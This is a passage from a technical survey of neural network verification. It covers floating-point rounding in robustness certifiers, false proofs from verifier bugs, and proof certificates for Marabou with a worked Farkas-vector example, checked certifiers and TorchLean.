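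CIFAR-10 loses far more than the others because its inputs are larger relative to ε. Rounding error grows with the size of the input, whereas L·ε grows with ε. A typical CIFAR-10 input is 207 times as large as its ε, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.16 percentage points. On average, the rounding allowance for CIFAR-10 is slightly larger than L·ε. The loss also grew, from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, when Murray widened the hidden layers of the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons, although it stayed at 1.4 or less with the measurements.

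The certifier rejected every known false certificate. On the three networks with very large biases, it certified no images at the standard ε. This is correct for the images whose robustness had been refuted, but it may be too strict for many of the others.

Murray also compared the certifier with the version of GPUPoly in ERAN, a public toolkit. ERAN always runs GPUPoly in float64, and GPUPoly's guarantee applies only to the format it runs in. A user who verifies a float32 network with the standard settings therefore gets a certificate for a float64 network. When Murray made GPUPoly run in float32, it verified 90.46% of MNIST images but at most 0.02% on each of the four other image networks, mainly because its own rounding made its ranges too wide.

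For a more favourable comparison, Murray modified GPUPoly to calculate in float64 while allowing for float32 rounding in the network's multiplications. The next table gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly and each tool certified as robust.

| Network | Murray, no allowance | Murray, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, no allowance | GPUPoly, modified for float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
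| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

GPUPoly loses more certificates because it widens every product separately, and the widening compounds as the analysis works back through the layers. The modified version is not a sound float32 verifier, since it allows too little for the network's additions and nothing for the rounding of its input. It also had an easier task, because its region of allowed pixel changes fits inside Murray's. Both differences help GPUPoly. The networks were all trained with a method that keeps Lipschitz constants small, which favours Murray. The comparison is good evidence that GPUPoly's allowance for rounding makes it lose many certificates in float32, but weaker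 evidence about which tool would do better on networks trained in other ways. In float64, neither tool lost any certificates to rounding.

Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Without the rounding allowance, the Python program exactly reproduces the verified certifier's outputs on three networks. The Rocq proof assumes one fixed order of addition, and the extension to every order relies on the classical result. Neither the proof nor the classical result covers the Winograd algorithm, which does more than reorder the same products, or other specialised hardware routines.

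### Safer solvers and integer networks

Exact search could use a solver with exact or safely rounded arithmetic. An exact solver would have avoided MIPVerify's error on the altered MNIST network, but its proofs would still apply only to the real-arithmetic network. Computing with exact fractions is also slow. For the CIFAR-10 network, computing the spectral norms exactly took tens of hours, while Murray needed 19.5 seconds in float64 with a bound on the rounding error. Tsao and Talbot are developing a GPU constraint solver that uses safely rounded intervals, but have only preliminary results so far.

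In *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues present FMIPVerify, which uses intervals to include the network's own rounding in the constraints. According to Murray, they tested it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. Results from this kind of encoding hold for the deployed network only if the solver's arithmetic is also reliable.

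Another option is to quantize the network, storing its weights and intermediate values as integers or fixed-point numbers. Integer addition is exact as long as nothing overflows, so the order of addition no longer matters. The network still rounds when it scales a result back to fewer digits, but at known places and by a fixed rule. Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, encode this arithmetic bit for bit as a MILP problem. Their tool solved more problems than earlier SMT methods on most benchmarks, and took about a tenth of the time on problems both could solve. The proof applies only to the quantized network, so the owner has to deploy that version and accept any loss of accuracy.

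One can also prove the property first and choose the arithmetic afterwards. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, 2025) does this for neural networks that control vehicles and aircraft. The proof shows that the whole system stays safe indefinitely even if the network's output is off by up to a stated amount. An automatic tool then selects a fixed-point format for each part of the network so that the total rounding error stays below that amount. This works well for a controller that stays safe despite small errors, but it requires a mathematical model of the vehicle, and an image classifier has no such model.

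### Checking the program itself

The most direct approach is to verify the network's source code with tools made for ordinary software. These tools can account for the number formats, the order of operations and the mathematical library, so they can find errors that no real-arithmetic verifier could detect, such as the falling SoftSign function.

Manino and colleagues tested how well this works on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, their benchmark of 912 C programs ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answers in advance because they had either built the programs to be safe or unsafe or tried every possible input. They ran eight leading software verifiers with the settings that the tools' developers use in competitions.

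On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, an incorrect one for 3%, and none for the other 86%. About one in five of their verdicts was therefore wrong. They could not reliably check more than a single layer at a time. Many also lacked full support for mathematical functions such as tanh, but adding the missing code helped little.

Even a correct result at this level depends on the compiler. Miné notes that compilers may carry out parts of a calculation in a more precise format than the programmer requested, so the running program differs from the code the tool examined. The approach also needs complete source code, which is easier to obtain for a small embedded controller than for a network running through PyTorch on a GPU.

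The tools are improving, partly because their developers now have suitable test cases. Manino and colleagues found that most verifiers did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after the release of the first version of the benchmark. The main annual competition for software verifiers has included the second version since 2026.

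## Can a verifier prove that its answer is right?

Some verifiers can issue a proof certificate with an UNSAT answer. A separate, much simpler program can use the certificate to confirm that the property holds. This check is useful because verifiers are large programs, and either rounding errors or ordinary bugs can lead to a wrong UNSAT answer. The answer alone doesn't show whether the verifier worked correctly.

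### Ordinary bugs

At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a set of problems about vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, but according to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the result was unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

To catch such errors, Zhou and colleagues built small networks for which they knew the right answer. They picked an input near the edge of each region and trained the network to misclassify it narrowly, while classifying the rest of the region correctly. In two networks they measured, changing each input value by less than 0.001 on average was enough to restore the right class. They kept only the counterexamples that strong search programs failed to find, which left 206 in 26 networks. A verifier that answers UNSAT for one of these regions must have a bug.

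Of the four verifiers tested, only PyRAT gave no false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs on two networks with average pooling, which slides a window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their mean. Both tools get their bounds from the auto_LiRPA library, which treated the window as always moving by its own width. In these networks it moved by a different distance, so the library bounded the wrong function. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 29 of 30 regions in two vision transformers and a network with tanh activation. The developers suspected Marabou's link to the Gurobi solver but did not find the cause. On plain ReLU networks without pooling, none of the tools gave a false proof.

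The pooling bug shows a weakness in comparing tools with one another. Two verifiers agreed on a wrong answer because they shared code. The developers of auto_LiRPA have fixed the bug, and VNN-COMP 2025 included problems of this kind, as Kaulen and colleagues report.

Verifiers still make errors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These totals include claimed violations without a valid counterexample, so they do not show how many proofs were false. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results, although its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code from their instructions. Evidence that does not depend on a verifier's code becomes more valuable if people read less of that code.

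### A proof for a toy network

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to Marabou, which combines the simplex method with case splits, as Reluplex does. They illustrate the method with a network of two inputs and two ReLUs:

b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁), b₂ = −2f₁, f₂ = ReLU(b₂), y = f₂.

Here x₁ lies between 2 and 3, and x₂ between −1 and 1. The task is to prove that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. This is easy to do by hand. Since b₁ is at least 1, b₂ is at most −2 and y is always 0. The verifier has to produce a proof that a simple program can check.

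It starts by assuming the opposite, that y does lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and writes each linear equation with zero on the right:

- E1: x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0
- E2: −2f₁ − b₂ = 0
- E3: f₂ − y = 0

f₂ equals y, so it also lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The ReLUs are not linear, so the verifier splits each one into two cases. An active ReLU has a non-negative input and adds an equation, either E4 (b₁ − f₁ = 0) or E5 (b₂ − f₂ = 0). An inactive ReLU has an input of at most 0 and an output of exactly 0. The splits form a tree, and the proof is complete when every branch ends in a contradiction, at a leaf. This tree has three leaves.

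Suppose the first ReLU is inactive, so that b₁ ≤ 0. Multiplying E1 by −1 gives

−x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0.

The left side is largest when x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and b₁ = 0, where it equals −2 + 1 + 0 = −1. It cannot reach the required 0, so this case is impossible.

If instead the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive, then f₂ = 0, but f₂ must be at least 0.25. These bounds conflict directly, so the certificate only has to specify f₂.

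That leaves the case in which both ReLUs are active. Adding −2 times E1, 1 times E2 and −2 times E4 gives

−2(x₁ − x₂ − b₁) + (−2f₁ − b₂) − 2(b₁ − f₁) = −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0.

If the second ReLU is active, then b₂ ≥ 0, so the left side is at most −2·2 + 2·1 − 0 = −2. Again it cannot reach 0, and the property holds.

The multipliers for the five equations, (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), form a Farkas vector. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a vector exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Checking the vector takes only a few multiplications and additions, even when finding it takes a long search.

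The check does not depend on how Marabou found the vector. Every equation has zero on the right, so any linear combination of them is also valid. A bug or rounding error in the search can produce a useless vector, but it cannot make a false claim pass a correct checker. The checker also confirms that the tree starts from the right query and that each split includes both cases of its ReLU.

### Building the vectors during the search

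Marabou builds Farkas vectors as it tightens bounds, rather than looking for them at the end. Storing a proof for every new bound would be wasteful, because a run can tighten bounds many thousands of times and most of the new bounds are not used in the final contradiction. Marabou therefore keeps just two vectors per variable, one each to justify its current lower and upper bounds.

Bounds that come from the query or from a case split need no justification, so their vectors contain only zeros. Suppose Marabou then uses an equation xᵢ = Σcⱼxⱼ to find a new upper bound for xᵢ. The new bound uses the upper bound of xⱼ where cⱼ is positive and the lower bound where it is negative. The new vector combines the corresponding vectors in the same way:

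v_upper(xᵢ) = Σ_{cⱼ>0} cⱼ·v_upper(xⱼ) + Σ_{cⱼ<0} cⱼ·v_lower(xⱼ) + v(equation),

where v(equation) contains the multipliers that produce the equation itself. Lower bounds work the same way with the roles reversed. With both ReLUs active, the toy network goes through three steps:

| Equation used | New bound | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ = x₁ − x₂ | b₁ ≥ 2 − 1 = 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| f₁ = b₁ | f₁ ≥ 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
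| b₂ = −2f₁ | b₂ ≤ −2 | −2·(1, 0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

The bound b₂ ≤ −2 contradicts b₂ ≥ 0. Subtracting the lower bound's vector, which is all zeros, from the upper bound's vector gives the Farkas vector used above. Each vector relates its bound directly to the original bounds, so the intermediate steps can be discarded.

Some deductions rely on the ReLU. If f = ReLU(b) and Marabou has found that f ≤ 5, then b ≤ 5, because a ReLU's input never exceeds its output. Before Marabou splits on that ReLU, there may be no linear equation that yields this bound, in which case no Farkas vector can justify it. Marabou therefore stores the deduction as a lemma containing the new bound, the rule that produced it and the vector that justifies f ≤ 5. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list. Once it has confirmed the lemma, it treats b ≤ 5 as given for the rest of that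 branch.

### The test on ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of 45 networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of the 180 queries, and the proof trees for those results had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The proof check failed at 77 of these leaves, across 16 queries.

They passed the 77 failed leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic. It took under 20 seconds per leaf to confirm that all 77 were UNSAT. Marabou's answers were therefore right, but some of its vectors were wrong, probably because of rounding. Such a solver would be too slow for whole networks, but here it had to check only about one leaf in 19,000.

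Producing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the original query. The full overhead may be higher, because Isac and colleagues switched off parts of Marabou that could not yet record proofs. The proofs also did not cover preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search begins, so a mistake at that stage could lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

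Proofs can also become very large, because the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Better engineering can shrink some proofs, but probably not all. If every UNSAT query had a proof of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP, which few researchers expect.

### Who checks the checker?

The original checker is a short C++ program. It avoids division, which makes its arithmetic more stable, but it still uses floating point and could have bugs. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. Imandra calculates with exact numbers and can prove theorems about the same code it runs.

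The new checker adds the bounds to the combined equation, each written as a quantity that cannot be negative. For the leaf with both ReLUs active, it computes

(−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂) + 2(x₁ − 2) + 2(1 − x₂) + b₂ = −2.

If any permitted values satisfied the constraints, the first bracket would be 0 and every other term would be at least 0, so the total could not be negative. The variables cancel, so the checker only has to confirm that the remaining number is negative.

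Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra that whenever the checker accepts a leaf, the linear constraints there have no solution. They also proved that the two cases of a ReLU split cover every possibility, and that all eight of Marabou's rules for lemmas are correct. They left for future work the proof that would combine these results to show that the original query is UNSAT whenever the checker accepts the whole tree. A user must also trust Imandra and the step that converts Marabou's output into Imandra's format.

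On 90 UNSAT queries about a network that steers a small robot, both checkers accepted every proof. The Imandra checker, which uses exact arithmetic, took about 106 seconds per proof, roughly 2,000 times as long as the C++ checker, which took about 0.05 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the gap to data structures they chose to make the theorems easier to prove, so a faster version may be possible.

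Developers can instead prove the verifier itself correct once, so that its individual answers need no certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) does this for the Lipschitz-based certifier described in the previous section. The approach suits that certifier because the program is simple. Desmartin and colleagues consider it close to infeasible for a program as complex as Marabou. Developers would also have to update the proof whenever they changed the verified code. With certificates, they can change the verifier freely, but every answer requires extra storage and checking time.

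### A valid proof about the ideal network

The equations in a Marabou certificate describe the real-arithmetic network, so even a perfect checker establishes only that the property holds for that network. The certificate does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

Two of the networks described earlier show the difference. For the altered MNIST classifier of Zombori and colleagues, the solver's conclusion was false even in exact arithmetic, so no valid certificate for it can exist and an exact checker would have caught the error. For the network that Szász and colleagues built around a sum with 512 ones, an exact checker would correctly accept a proof based on the exact total, but the deployed network could still violate the property.

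Formally verifying the verifier has the same limit, which is why Murray could find false certificates from Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier. Murray supplies the missing error terms for that certifier with a theory of rounding checked in Rocq, but there is no equivalent theory for Marabou's certificates.

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. In VNN-COMP 2026, a counterexample had to lie exactly within the permitted region, but its output could miss the condition for a violation by up to 10⁻⁴ when the organisers ran the network. A counterexample that missed the condition within this tolerance earned full points but did not count as evidence against a tool that had answered UNSAT, so two tools could give opposite answers to the same question and both earn points.

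### Certificates for faster verifiers

Marabou's certificates depend on the simplex method, while the best tools in VNN-COMP combine bound propagation on a GPU with case splits. To extend certificates to faster methods, researchers must find a record of those methods' work that a simple program can check.

A verifier can save work by checking a smaller network in place of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this with CORA, a verifier that merges neurons with similar ranges. In the paper's example, three neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and feed the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. CORA removes all three and adds their possible contribution, [−0.55, −0.45], to the output's bias, which becomes an interval.

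The certificate would then combine a Marabou proof that the smaller network has the property with a proof that the smaller network's output range always contains the original network's output. Elboher and colleagues expect smaller proofs, but in 2025 they had not yet implemented or tested the method. A user would have to trust the checkers for both proofs, and the result would still apply to exact arithmetic.

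*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for defining, running and verifying networks inside the theorem prover Lean. It accepts certificates in the style of α,β-CROWN, which contain the range of each ReLU's input, the linear bounds for each operation and, where needed, the assumption that a ReLU is active or inactive. The checker repeats the calculation step by step and rejects the certificate if the bounds do not match. If a certificate assumes one case for a ReLU, a proof of the whole property must also cover the other case.

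TorchLean includes an exact model of float32 arithmetic, with theorems that relate it to real arithmetic, so in principle it can support proofs about rounded calculations. But the model is slow. In one experiment with a neural controller, a stage took about 1,212 seconds with the model, compared with about 0.015 seconds in Python. TorchLean normally runs on ordinary floating-point hardware, and Lean's logical core cannot reason about the results. The user has to trust the hardware and any GPU code to behave like the formal model.

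Even the results that George and colleagues label as verified by Lean depend on more than Lean's logical core. On 30 MNIST properties, their checker confirmed 6, whereas an external program without the Lean check reported 13. The checker used fast, rounded arithmetic for this test, and a Python script had converted the networks and properties into a format it could read.

The developers of NeuralSAT, which also combines bound propagation with case splits, have published their own method for generating and checking proofs. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP is to require every tool to prove its UNSAT answers. In 2026 the competition still accepted those answers without proofs.
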